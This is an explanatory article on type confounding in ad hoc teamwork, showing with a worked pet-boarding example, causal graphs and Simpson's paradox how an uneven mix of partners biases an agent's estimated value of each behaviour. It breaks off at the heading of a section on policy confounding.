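# Type confounding in learning to work with partners: how the mix of partners biases the estimated value of an agent's behaviour

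## Partners, types and the causal terms needed

Type confounding is a bias that can arise when an agent learns to work with unfamiliar partners by sorting them into types and keeping an average score for each behaviour it has tried with each type. Xing, Gu and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a pet boarding shop in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023). Alice, the owner, looks after animals that are mostly new to her. Some pets want company in a strange place and others prefer solitude, so she has two routines, and after each stay she notes whether the customer gave good feedback. Suppose that kittens are harder to please than adult cats under either routine, and that Alice has used the first routine mostly with adults and the second mostly with kittens. The first routine will look better than it is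 in her records for "cats", because she used it mostly with the cats that are easier to please. She may then choose the first routine for all cats, even if the second works better for both kittens and adults.

### Ad hoc teamwork and partner types

Alice's position is a simple case of ad hoc teamwork, which is cooperation with partners the agent has not trained with and has no agreed conventions with. Much of the literature calls these partners "teammates". Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) set ad hoc teamwork as a formal challenge for AI research in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, although work on the problem had begun some years earlier. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) give three assumptions that characterise it in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*. The agent cannot settle roles or train with its partners before the task starts. It cannot directly change its partners' policies,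 though its actions may influence what they do. All the partners share the main goal, even if some have side interests, such as a midfielder who earns a bonus for assists. Someone who joins a drop-in football match is in roughly this situation. She can guess that a fast teammate will make a good striker and play accordingly, but she cannot practise with the team first.

In most practical tasks, an agent meets any given partner only occasionally, and Xing and colleagues note that learning a separate behaviour for each one is then too demanding. The agent would also have no learned behaviour to use with a new partner. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) notes that the space of possible partner behaviours is infinite, and that a small set of types reduces it to a few points for which the agent can plan.

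*JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for the field, divides the usual procedure into constructing a population of training partners, training the agent with partners drawn from that population, and testing it with partners held back from training. A type-based agent groups the training partners into types and learns one behaviour for each. When it meets a new partner, it watches for a while, infers the partner's most likely type, and applies the behaviour it learned for that type.

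In the older systems a person wrote the types by hand. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, called their version Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA. The designer supplies a set of hypothetical types, each a programme that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for every action the partner might take next. The agent begins with a prior probability P(θ) for each type θ and, after a history H, updates it by Bayes' rule:

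Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ L(H | θ′) P(θ′)

Here L(H | θ) is the probability that a partner of type θ would have taken the actions in the history. The agent then plans ahead and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, weighting the types by these probabilities.

*Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2016) describes PLASTIC, which reuses what an agent has learned with past teams and assumes that new partners somewhat resemble old ones. The tests used more than 40 unknown teams on one task and 7 on another. Although independent developers had written these teams without trying to make them alike, the agent found enough similarity to adapt quickly.

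Handwritten types need a designer who knows the domain well. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability*, doubt that a fixed list can cover the variety of human players in a game such as Hanabi, which is a cooperative card game. Their system, ODITS, instead learns a continuous representation of how the current partners are affecting the task. LIAM, from Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is similar. A recurrent network compresses the agent's own observations and actions into a vector, called an embedding. During training, a second network learns to reconstruct the partner's observations and actions from this vector, which makes the vector carry information about the partner. The agent's policy takes the embedding as an extra input.

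*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) presents MeLIBA, a system that keeps a probability distribution over learned vector representations of a partner and separates the partner's lasting character from its momentary state. Zintgraf and colleagues describe the learned variables as a continuous version of types. A type is then better thought of as a region of the vector space than as a label, because the agent treats partners with nearby vectors in much the same way.

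Several systems of 2025 and 2026 keep the procedure and change its components. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) trains a recurrent classifier to recognise known teams from partial observations, then blends a library of policies, one per team and task, according to the classifier's probabilities. *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses a language model as the classifier in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that serves as a standard test bed. The model receives a summary of the partner's opening moves, compares it with descriptions of five types and with examples of earlier partners, and selects a type. The policy trained for that type then plays the rest of the game. In one kitchen layout this method identified the right type 96% of the time, against 58% for PLASTIC. The average returns were much closer, 146 against 134, with a wide spread across runs. Better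 classification does not prevent type confounding, because the bias is in the value assigned to the type and remains when the agent has identified the type correctly.

Other recent agents have no library of types. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained ordinary recurrent agents with varied partners and found that the agents' memory came to encode how fast each partner was at each subtask. The effect was strongest when the agent could decide which subtask the partner worked on. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, pair a fixed language-model planner with a Bayesian estimate of the skill the partner is currently executing, and interrupt the plan only when the partner's actions contradict that estimate. A planner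 that is not trained on outcomes with partners cannot learn a biased value for each type from them.

Language-model agents may have other difficulties with unfamiliar partners. In *NestRL* (2026), a language-model agent succeeded every time with partners that did not adapt, but only 33% of the time with adaptive partners of differing capabilities. An agent trained with adaptive partners succeeded 77% of the time with the latter group. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 language models on mazes and found that nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. Learned-embedding methods also remain in use, and the *JaxAHT* benchmark includes two of them, LIAM and MeLIBA. No algorithm in the benchmark was consistently best, and modelling the partner helped mainly in tasks with distinct roles.

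### Instances, values and the shared best response

A partner type, θ, is a category of partners thought to call for the same behaviour from the agent. A partner instance, n, is a single partner of that type or a narrower category within it. In the shop, "cat" is a type, and "kitten" and "adult cat" are instances. A behaviour, π, is a policy the agent can follow, such as one of Alice's routines. The outcome, y, is the result of the cooperation. It is usually the total reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted, but it can simply be whether a customer is satisfied. The value of a behaviour for a type is its average outcome with partners of that type. The best response to a partner or type is the behaviour with the highest expected outcome.

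Some of this literature defines "type" more strictly. Albrecht and colleagues use it to mean a "blackbox" programme that specifies a partner's complete behaviour. Two partners of the same type would then act identically given the same history, so there would be no instances to distinguish within a type. Type confounding requires a looser sense, in which partners of the same type are similar but not identical. Practical systems mostly use types this way, whatever their formal definitions, because no designer's short list of types matches real partners exactly.

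Type-based learning assumes that all instances of a type share a best response. Xing and colleagues call this assumption fundamental to ad hoc teamwork, because it lets a behaviour learned with some partners carry over to others of the same type. The assumption would fail if, for example, kittens did best with company and adult cats with solitude. No single routine would then suit every cat, and Alice would need finer types. This problem comes from how the types are defined and is different from type confounding.

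Type confounding can occur even when the assumption of a shared best response holds perfectly. Under that assumption, the same behaviour works best with every instance, but some instances can still be harder to work with than others. For example, kittens and adult cats may both do best with the second routine, while kittens produce worse feedback under either one. Such differences are enough to distort an average.

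### Causal graphs

The terms for describing the distortion come from causal inference, the study of how to tell an action's effect from an association. Xing and colleagues take theirs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects, such as from rain to wet pavement.

A common cause affects two variables. A larger fire brings more fire engines and does more damage, so the number of engines and the damage rise together even though the engines reduce the damage. A common cause of an action and the outcome used to judge it is called a confounder.

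The do-operator distinguishes imposing an action from observing it. The average damage at fires that five engines attended is an observation, and those fires were probably big. The average damage if a rule sent five engines to every fire, whatever its size, is written with do(five engines). In the graph, do() removes every arrow that points into the action, because the usual causes no longer determine it.

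A back-door path is a route between action and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the action, as in fire engines sent ← size of fire → damage. It produces an association between action and outcome that the action doesn't cause. Comparing only fires of the same size blocks the path.

A collider is a variable on a path that has two of the path's arrows pointing into it. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is flat or its tank is empty. These faults can be unrelated among all cars, but among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. A collider blocks a path, but selecting or sorting cases by the collider opens it.

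### The graph behind type confounding

Xing and colleagues describe training with four variables and four arrows:

- instance → behaviour (n → π)
- instance → outcome (n → y)
- behaviour → outcome (π → y)
- instance → type (n → θ)

The first arrow represents an agent in training adapting its behaviour to its current partner. For example, Alice may have started leaving kittens alone because they hid from her. The next two arrows show that the result depends on both the partner and how the agent treats it. The last arrow runs from instance to type because the agent, or its designer, builds the category from the partners. The order changes at deployment, when the agent first infers the new partner's type and then uses that type to select its behaviour.

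In the training graph, the instance is a common cause of behaviour and outcome, so the back-door path behaviour ← instance → outcome is open. The type does not lie on that path. Looking only at cats removes the difference between cats and dogs from Alice's comparison, but the cats still differ among themselves, and her choice of routine still depended on those differences. Sorting by type therefore does not remove the bias unless the types are fine enough to leave no relevant variation within them. The outcome is a collider between behaviour and instance, so if Alice studied only her satisfied customers, she could create a link between routine and age that her full records did not contain.

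The graph also assumes that the instance is the only confounder and that the agent can observe it, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge. Both assumptions may fail in real training. If Alice gave more company on quiet days, and quiet days calmed the animals, the graph would need to include the quietness of the day as another common cause.

A behaviour has two values with a given type. The naive value, E[y | π, θ], is the average outcome recorded for the behaviour over the instances of that type it was used with. The causal value, E[y | do(π), θ], is the average outcome if the agent used the behaviour with the whole population of that type. Xing and colleagues write both as probabilities of reaching the best possible outcome. Type confounding is the bias in the naive value that arises because the instance influenced both the behaviour and the outcome.

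Xing and colleagues introduced the term in July 2023 at the 40th International Conference on Machine Learning, along with a correction method called CTCAT. They write that earlier work on ad hoc teamwork had not noticed the problem. Statisticians had long known the underlying pattern. In its extreme form, called Simpson's paradox, the ranking within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

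## How far the estimate is off, and why more data does not help

Alice's records for cats cover 2,000 stays, 1,000 under each routine. Behaviour 1 pleased 600 customers and behaviour 2 pleased 500, so she takes behaviour 1 to be the best response to cats. Later she splits the same stays by the age of the cat. In the example that Xing and colleagues constructed, the counts are:

| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 |
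|---|---|---|
| Kittens | 75 of 250 (30%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| Adult cats | 525 of 750 (70%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| All cats | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Behaviour 2 is ten points better than behaviour 1 with both kittens and adults, yet ten points worse with cats as a whole. This happens because three quarters of the stays under behaviour 1 were with adult cats, while three quarters of those under behaviour 2 were with kittens. Customer satisfaction is 40 points higher for adults than for kittens, but differs by only ten points between the behaviours, so the bottom row mostly reflects which cats each behaviour happened to be used with.

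### Simpson's paradox and the choice of table

This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about such tables in 1951. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had reported similar effects around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data, in which the share of cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

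If Alice trusted every row of her table, she would use behaviour 2 when she knew the cat's age, whether it was a kitten or an adult, and behaviour 1 when she didn't. The statistician Melvin Novick called the medical version of this advice "ridiculous". Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that which row she should act on depends on the causal graph and cannot be determined from the numbers alone.

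The same counts would support a different conclusion if the story behind them changed. Suppose Alice had chosen the routine for each cat by tossing a coin, and the two upper rows stood for cats that were still unsettled after the first night and cats that had settled. Behaviour 1 would then have settled 750 of its 1,000 cats and behaviour 2 only 250. Settling the cat is part of how a routine pleases the customer, so comparing settled cats only with other settled cats would leave out most of what behaviour 1 achieves. The bottom row would then be the right one to use, and behaviour 1 really would be better.

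Pearl's rule for telling these cases apart is the back-door criterion. An analyst should split the data by a variable if the action does not affect it and if it blocks every path between the action and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. A cat's age meets both conditions in the training graph. The variable for whether the cat settled does not meet the first, because the routine affects it. In some graphs, neither the total nor the subgroups give the right answer, because another common cause still connects the action to the outcome.

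Philosophers still disagree about why the reversal surprises people. Pearl thinks people read the percentages as effects, which cannot reverse in this way. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the reversal is just as surprising with red and blue marbles poured from two bags into a box, where no cause and effect is involved. Alice can leave this dispute about psychology open, because she wants to know the effect of a routine, and for that she needs the graph.

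### The causal value and the naive value

Xing and colleagues turn the example into two formulas, one for the value Alice wants and one for the estimate she has. Here y is a success, such as a satisfied customer. The same steps work for a numerical reward, with averages in place of probabilities.

The derivation of the causal value starts from the law of total probability, by which an overall rate is the rate for each instance multiplied by that instance's share, summed over the instances:

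p(y | do(π), θ) = Σ_n p(y | do(π), θ, n) · p(n | do(π), θ)

Neither factor is something Alice can read off her records yet, because both contain a do(). Three steps remove them.

1. In the first factor, the instance is fixed, which blocks the only back-door path in the training graph. Among kittens alone, the association between routine and satisfaction is therefore the effect of the routine, and p(y | do(π), θ, n) equals p(y | π, θ, n).
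2. The type can also go from this factor. Every path from type to outcome passes through the instance, so someone who knows that the animal is a kitten learns nothing more about the outcome from the label "cat". This leaves p(y | π, n).
3. In the second factor, do(π) deletes the arrow from instance to behaviour. The behaviour and the instance are then connected only through the outcome, which is a collider and blocks the path. In the shop, this means that imposing a routine on all cats does not change how many of them are kittens. The factor becomes p(n | θ), the population mix.

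For the third step, Xing and colleagues describe a path that runs directly between outcome and type. In the training graph it goes through the instance, but the collider blocks it either way. The result is their Theorem 4.1:

p(y | do(π), θ) = Σ_n p(y | π, n) · p(n | θ)

The naive value starts from the same law, without the do():

p(y | π, θ) = Σ_n p(y | π, θ, n) · p(n | π, θ)

The type drops out of the first factor for the reason given in step 2, which yields Theorem 4.2:

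p(y | π, θ) = Σ_n p(y | π, n) · p(n | π, θ)

The two theorems use the same success rates and differ only in how they weight them. The causal value weights them by the population mix, which is the same for every behaviour. The naive value weights them by the partner mix under the behaviour, p(n | π, θ), which can vary from one behaviour to another.

Alice's 2,000 stays include 1,000 kittens and 1,000 adults, so the population mix is half and half, provided that her records are typical of the cats she boards. The two values for each routine are then:

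- Behaviour 1, naive: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.6
- Behaviour 1, causal: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5
- Behaviour 2, naive: 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5
- Behaviour 2, causal: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

Theorem 4.1 also implies that a true effect cannot reverse. Because both behaviours have the same weights, the difference between their causal values is a weighted average of the differences within each instance. If behaviour 2 is better with every instance, all of those differences are positive, and so is their average. Pearl calls the general result a "sure-thing" theorem. It requires only that the action leave the shares of the subgroups unchanged, which holds in the cat example because a routine does not change whether a cat is a kitten or an adult.

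Xing and colleagues say the population mix is not directly accessible because behaviour and instance are dependent in the data. That seems too strong when the records identify every partner, since Alice can then count her kittens. Their reweighting theorem instead gives the same causal value using how often the agent used each behaviour with each instance.

### The bias as a covariance

That frequency is the propensity, p(π | n, θ). Alice used behaviour 1 with 250 of her 1,000 kittens, for example, so its propensity for kittens is 0.25. Bayes' rule connects the propensity to the two mixes:

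p(n | π, θ) = p(n | θ) · p(π | n, θ) / p(π | θ)

Here p(π | θ) is the share of all interactions with the type in which the agent used the behaviour. It is also the average propensity over the population mix. Write s(n) for the success rate p(y | π, n), e(n) for the propensity, and E for an average over the population mix. Putting Bayes' rule into Theorem 4.2 gives:

naive value = E[s · e] / E[e]

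The causal value is E[s]. Subtracting it leaves the bias:

naive − causal = (E[s · e] − E[s] · E[e]) / E[e] = Cov(s, e) / p(π | θ)

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. A behaviour's estimated value is therefore too high if the agent used it mostly with partners it works well with, and too low if the agent used it mostly with partners it works badly with. For behaviour 1 in the shop, the average product is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

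| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (kittens, adults) | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.8 |
| Propensity (kittens, adults) | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Covariance | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Share of all stays, p(π \| θ) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Naive value | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Causal value | 0.5 | 0.6 |

There is no bias if the propensity is the same for every instance, or if the behaviour works equally well with every instance. Otherwise, the relative size of the propensities matters more than their absolute size, because of the division by p(π | θ). Suppose Alice had tried behaviour 2 with only 1.5% of kittens and 0.5% of adults. These propensities differ by one percentage point, but their ratio is still three to one, so the bias is still −0.1. An agent can therefore misjudge a behaviour it has rarely tried as badly as one it uses often.

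Survey statisticians have long known this identity. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954 and uses it for the error in a sample average, replacing the propensity with the chance that a person's answer gets into the data. In epidemiology, VanderWeele and Arah (2011), in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*, derive similar bias formulas from the difference between a confounder's distribution in a treatment group and its distribution overall. The same difference separates Theorem 4.2 from Theorem 4.1.

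A simple formula gives the bias when a confounder has two values and shifts the outcome equally under both treatments. The bias is the difference in the confounder's prevalence between the treatment groups, multiplied by its effect on the outcome. Kittens made up 25% of the stays under behaviour 1 and 75% of those under behaviour 2, a difference of −0.5, and being a kitten lowers satisfaction by 0.4 under either behaviour. The bias is therefore (−0.5) × (−0.4) = +0.2, which turns a true difference of −0.1 into an apparent +0.1.

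The same formula gives the imbalance at which Alice's ranking flips. Behaviour 2 has a true lead of ten points, and each percentage point of imbalance in kittens reduces it by 0.4 points, so the ranking reverses once the imbalance passes 25 points. With 35% kittens under behaviour 1 and 65% under behaviour 2, behaviour 1 appears two points ahead. With 40% and 60%, behaviour 2 stays ahead by two points. An agent would then still pick the right behaviour on average, but a little noise could mislead it. If kittens had been more common under behaviour 1, the bias would have exaggerated behaviour 2's lead.

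These formulas treat a behaviour as a single choice with a single outcome. In a longer task the agent makes many choices, and the partner can influence each of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this case as a confounded Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which a hidden variable affects both the actions and what follows from them. It explains that a value calculated from the observed transitions is biased if those transitions differ from the ones that imposed actions would produce. Reweighting the records does not remove the bias if the weights use a propensity that ignores the hidden variable. For example, if Alice weighted her stays by the overall rate of each routine, every stay would get the same weight because both rates are 50%, and she would get the same 60% against 50% as before.

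### When no mix can reverse the ranking

A behaviour's naive value is a weighted average of its success rates with different partners, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. If behaviour 2 does better with its worst partner than behaviour 1 does with its best, then behaviour 2 has the higher naive value, whatever the mix of partners or the agent's habits.

Alice's cats do not meet this condition, since behaviour 2 pleases only 40% of kitten owners and behaviour 1 pleases 70% of adult cats' owners. Suppose behaviour 2 pleased 75% of one group of owners and 85% of the other. Its worst result would then be better than behaviour 1's best, so the condition would be met. With the original lopsided mix, behaviour 2 would score 77.5% and behaviour 1 would score 60%. The condition ensures that the ranking is right, but the estimated values can still be wrong. Here the apparent lead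 of 17.5 points is well short of the true lead of 30.

The converse also holds. If the two ranges overlap, some subgroup sizes would reverse the ranking, even when one behaviour is better with every instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Mittal (1991). Such a reversal can happen only if behaviour and instance are linked.

Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009), reported in the same article, suggest that full reversals are rare, occurring in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. But the training record of an agent that adapts to its partners is not a random table, so this figure is a poor guide to how often type confounding reverses a ranking. It also excludes cases where the bias distorts a value without changing the ranking.

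### Why more records of the same kind do not help

Xing and colleagues argue that collecting more data cannot solve type confounding, because the bias comes from the structure of the graph, which stays the same however many interactions the agent records. (Their experiment on this point varied how long the agent watched each partner, not the number of interactions recorded.) The covariance formula supports their argument, because it contains success rates, propensities and shares but not the number of interactions.

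What more data does reduce is the random error. If Alice has m stays under each routine and each is an independent draw, the standard error of the naive difference is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / m + 0.5 × 0.5 / m) = 0.7 / √m

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The naive difference, behaviour 1 minus behaviour 2, converges to +0.10, while the true difference is −0.10.

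| Stays per behaviour | Standard error | 95% interval around +0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.111 | −0.12 to +0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | +0.057 to +0.143 |
| 100,000 | 0.0022 | +0.096 to +0.104 |

With 40 stays per routine, the interval is wide enough to include the true value. With 1,000, the estimate is nine standard errors from the true value, and with 100,000 it is ninety. As the data grew, Alice would go from a vague impression to near certainty in favour of the wrong routine.

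Meng describes this effect in surveys as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". His main example is the 2016 US presidential election, for which he estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support to a survey. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. The bias in Alice's shop arises differently, but there too more data narrows the interval around the wrong number.

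Reinforcement learning has its own version. Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit (2024), in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators*, give an example with a single decision between two actions, a₀ and a₁. A hidden variable z is 0 a third of the time and 1 the rest of the time. The chances of a reward are:

| | z = 0 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action a₀ | 1/6 | 1/3 |
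| Action a₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 |

(The paper mistakenly prints the condition for the 1/6 as z = 1.) Action a₁ is better in both columns. The agent that produced the data could see z and always took a₁ when z was 0 and a₀ when z was 1. A learner that sees these records but not z finds that a₀ earned a reward a third of the time and a₁ only a quarter of the time, so it chooses a₀. The causal values are 5/18 (about 0.28) for a₀ and 5/12 (about 0.42) for a₁. Linial and colleagues stress that the wrong choice persists "even in the limit of infinite data".

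Their example is harder than Alice's in one respect, because the agent never took a₁ when z was 1, whereas Alice tried both routines with both ages. Even with z added later, the agent's records would contain no information about how well a₁ works when z is 1.

### New information and new pairings

A different kind of data can help. Suppose Alice finds the cats' ages on her old booking forms. Without any new stays, she can compare the routines within each age group and average the two differences over the population mix. Her estimate moves from +0.10 to −0.10, and the standard error barely changes, at 0.023. Extra stays are then useful again, because they narrow the interval around the right value. Xing and colleagues' claim that "richer data" cannot directly solve the problem therefore holds for longer records, but not for records that add a missing confounder.

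*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical records, where a doctor's unrecorded intuition may affect both the treatment and the result. If the hidden factor could account for the apparent effect, it advises against trusting the evaluation until additional data resolves the confounding.

The agent does not need this information at deployment. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study systems whose logs contain every relevant variable but which must act without some of them (*Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*). An agent that trains with identified partners and then meets strangers is in much the same position. It can use the partners' identities during training to work out the value of each behaviour for the type, and afterwards it needs only the type. Kim and colleagues warn that the bias may build up in tasks with several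 steps, because earlier decisions affect later states and actions.

Adding variables indiscriminately is risky. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) examines whether a conclusion can reverse each time a study includes another explanatory variable. Pearl had already described a graph in which it can. In that graph, splitting the data by one variable gives the right answer, adding a second opens a path through a collider and makes the answer wrong, and adding a third corrects it. So a change in the result after a split is not evidence that the new result is better. Alice should split by age because age is a confounder.

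Alice could also leave the ages unrecorded and choose the routine by tossing a coin for each new cat. Kittens and adults would then be equally likely to get either routine, so both covariances would be zero. With 400 stays per routine, she could expect a difference of −0.10 and an interval from about −0.17 to −0.03. That would be enough to identify the better routine, which she could not do with 100,000 stays if she chose routines the old way.

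She would have to keep the new stays separate from the old ones. If she added them to her original 2,000 and took the overall averages, behaviour 1 would have pleased about 800 of 1,400 customers (57%) and behaviour 2 about 740 of 1,400 (53%), so behaviour 1 would still look better. The combined record would favour behaviour 2 only after more than 1,000 coin-toss stays per behaviour, and even then it would understate behaviour 2's lead.

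## Checking whether training ties behaviour to partner

In the shop, Alice used the two behaviours with different cats because she looked at each cat before choosing how to behave. Many training processes create no such link between partner and behaviour, so the naive value is right on average. Four questions about how a training process pairs partners with behaviours are usually enough to tell whether it creates this link.

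### Four questions about the set-up

1. Who or what assigned the partner? It could be a random draw from a fixed population, a schedule that reacts to the agent's results, or people choosing whom to play with.
2. What did the acting agent know about the partner when it chose its behaviour? It may have had a name, some minutes of observation, or nothing.
3. What does the learner condition on? The learner is the part of the system that estimates values. Its input may be the whole history of the interaction, a learned summary of it, or only a type label.
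4. Does the data pool different training stages or different agents?

Questions 2 and 3 concern this back-door path:

behaviour ← what the acting agent knew ← partner → outcome

The path is open if the acting agent used information about the partner that the learner lacks, as in Alice's shop.

Questions 1 and 4 concern a different path:

behaviour ← training stage or agent → partner → outcome

This path is open if the agent's behaviour and its partners both changed during training and the learner does not account for the training stage. It is also open if the data pools several agents that behaved differently and met different partners. Xing and colleagues list curiosity-based exploration and offline replay buffers (stores of past experience) among the reasons for an uneven partner mix. Both probably act through the training stage, since what counts as new to an agent changes as it learns.

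### Comparing partners row by row

If the data identifies the partners, a table of each behaviour's propensity with each partner can confirm the answers. The table has a row for each partner instance and a column for each behaviour. Alice's row for kittens is 25% and 75%, and her row for adult cats is 75% and 25%. The covariance formula implies that type confounding can occur only if rows within a type differ.

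Rows can also differ by chance. With 20 stays per row and each behaviour used about half the time, the gap between two rows has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a gap of 30 points is weak evidence of a real link. With 1,000 stays per row, the standard error is about 2 points. Unlike a gap that training creates, a chance gap shrinks as the data grows.

The table should describe the data as the learner uses it, so the analyst should count each stored episode as many times as the learner replays it. If the learner distinguishes more than the type, the rows need to match only within each group it distinguishes.

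Longer tasks may have no short list of behaviours to use as columns, but the columns can instead be the parts of the job that the agent takes on. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) counts how often, with each test partner, its Overcooked agent loads a pot, starts it, scoops the soup and serves it. The same count over training episodes would give a usable table.

### Learning from one's own experience

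Researchers disagree about when the problem arises. Xing and colleagues hold that it is built into type-based training, whether the types are handwritten labels or learned vectors and however many there are, because the causal graph stays the same. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in three steps that an agent learning from its own experience is free of hidden confounding.

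1. An agent that learns from its own actions has access to everything it acted on. The policy that collected the data and the policy the agent is learning therefore use the same observations. Schulte and Poupart call this condition observation-equivalence.
2. The learner then observes every direct cause of the agent's actions, apart from pure chance.
3. Every back-door path enters the action through one of its direct causes, so holding those causes fixed blocks all of them.

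If o stands for the observations and a for the action, the result is:

p(reward | o, a) = p(reward | o, do(a))

They prove the same for an action's long-run value.

Their main example is an athlete who is equally likely to be healthy or injured, and who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot from there scores only if the athlete is healthy and the goalkeeper is injured, and half of goalkeepers are injured. A coach who cannot see injuries finds that half of all close shots score. But if the coach told every player near the goal to shoot, only a quarter would score, because half of the players would be injured. The athlete avoids this mistake because she knows she is healthy, and a healthy player scores half of the time whether she chose the shot or the coach ordered it. The coach's error also affects estimates for longer plans. For a policy that shoots half of the time, the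 coach would estimate the value of having the ball near the goal as 1/3, when it is really 1/6.

Schulte and Poupart write about reinforcement learning in general, so applying their result to partner types takes some inference. Suppose that a random draw assigns each partner, that the agent is not told who it is, and that the learner keeps the whole history h of the interaction. The partner can then influence the agent's next choice only through h. Among interactions with the same history, every behaviour meets the same mix of partners:

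p(n | π, h) = p(n | h)

The back-door path is closed, so the naive value given h equals the causal value given h. The learner needs a record of what the acting agent saw, but not of who the partner was.

A variation on the shop shows this with numbers. Suppose Alice cannot tell a cat's age but notes whether it hides during its first hour, which 80% of kittens and 20% of adults do. She uses behaviour 2 with 90% of the cats that hide and with 10% of the others. The success rates still depend only on age and behaviour, as before. For 1,000 kittens and 1,000 adults, she can expect:

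| | Share of kittens under behaviour 1 | Share of kittens under behaviour 2 | Success of behaviour 1 | Success of behaviour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats that hid | 80% | 80% | 38% | 48% |
| Cats that did not hide | 20% | 20% | 62% | 72% |
| All cats | 26% | 74% | 59.6% | 50.4% |

Among cats that hid, both behaviours met the same share of kittens, and behaviour 2 has its true lead of ten points. The same is true among cats that did not hide. Alice gets the right answer in both groups without knowing any cat's age. If she drops the note about hiding and keeps only the label "cat", behaviour 1 appears nine points better.

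So the confounding path reopens when the agent acts on details of the history and the learner then reduces that history to a coarse type label. The path stays closed if the agent acted only on the label, because it then treated all partners of that type alike. "Own experience" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the safe case. An agent can learn entirely from its own actions and still be exposed to confounding if the part that estimates values receives less information than the part that acts.

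It also means that Xing and colleagues' claim about the format of types is too strong. If an agent acts on a learned vector, as LIAM and MeLIBA do, and its value estimates condition on the same vector, the partner influences the action only through that vector, so the path is closed for fresh data. Their experiment includes LIAM and MeLIBA, but the agents learned from a fixed store of interactions between other, previously trained policies and 10,000 partner instances, and the experimenters set the skew in the partner mix. The experiment is therefore evidence about learning from logs, but only weak evidence about agents that collect their own data. Their claim does have some practical support, because a learned vector changes during training and an agent may have based an old action on a detail that the current vector no longer contains.

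### Pooling training stages

Schulte and Poupart also count an agent's own replay buffer as safe, because every policy that contributed to it acted on the same kind of observations. In their model, however, the environment has a single fixed distribution of starting states. A hidden partner is part of the starting state, so the model doesn't cover a schedule that changes the partners during training.

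Suppose Alice chooses between the behaviours at random for two years. In the first year, 20% of her 1,000 cats are kittens, and she uses behaviour 1 for 80% of stays. In the second year, 80% of her 1,000 cats are kittens, and she uses behaviour 1 for 20% of stays. Behaviour 2 leads by ten points within each year. When she pools the years, 32% of the cats under behaviour 1 are kittens, against 68% under behaviour 2. Behaviour 1 then scores 57.2% and behaviour 2 scores 52.8%. The ranking reverses because the year is a common cause of the behaviour and the partner, even though she never adapted her behaviour to any individual cat.

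Keeping the whole history of each interaction only partly solves this problem. The history is empty at the start, so the learner has only averages pooled across partners. As the history grows, the learner can infer more about the partner, and the bias shrinks. If training always draws partners uniformly from a fixed population, the stage of training does not affect which partner the agent meets, so the buffer does not introduce bias in this way.

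### Policy confounding

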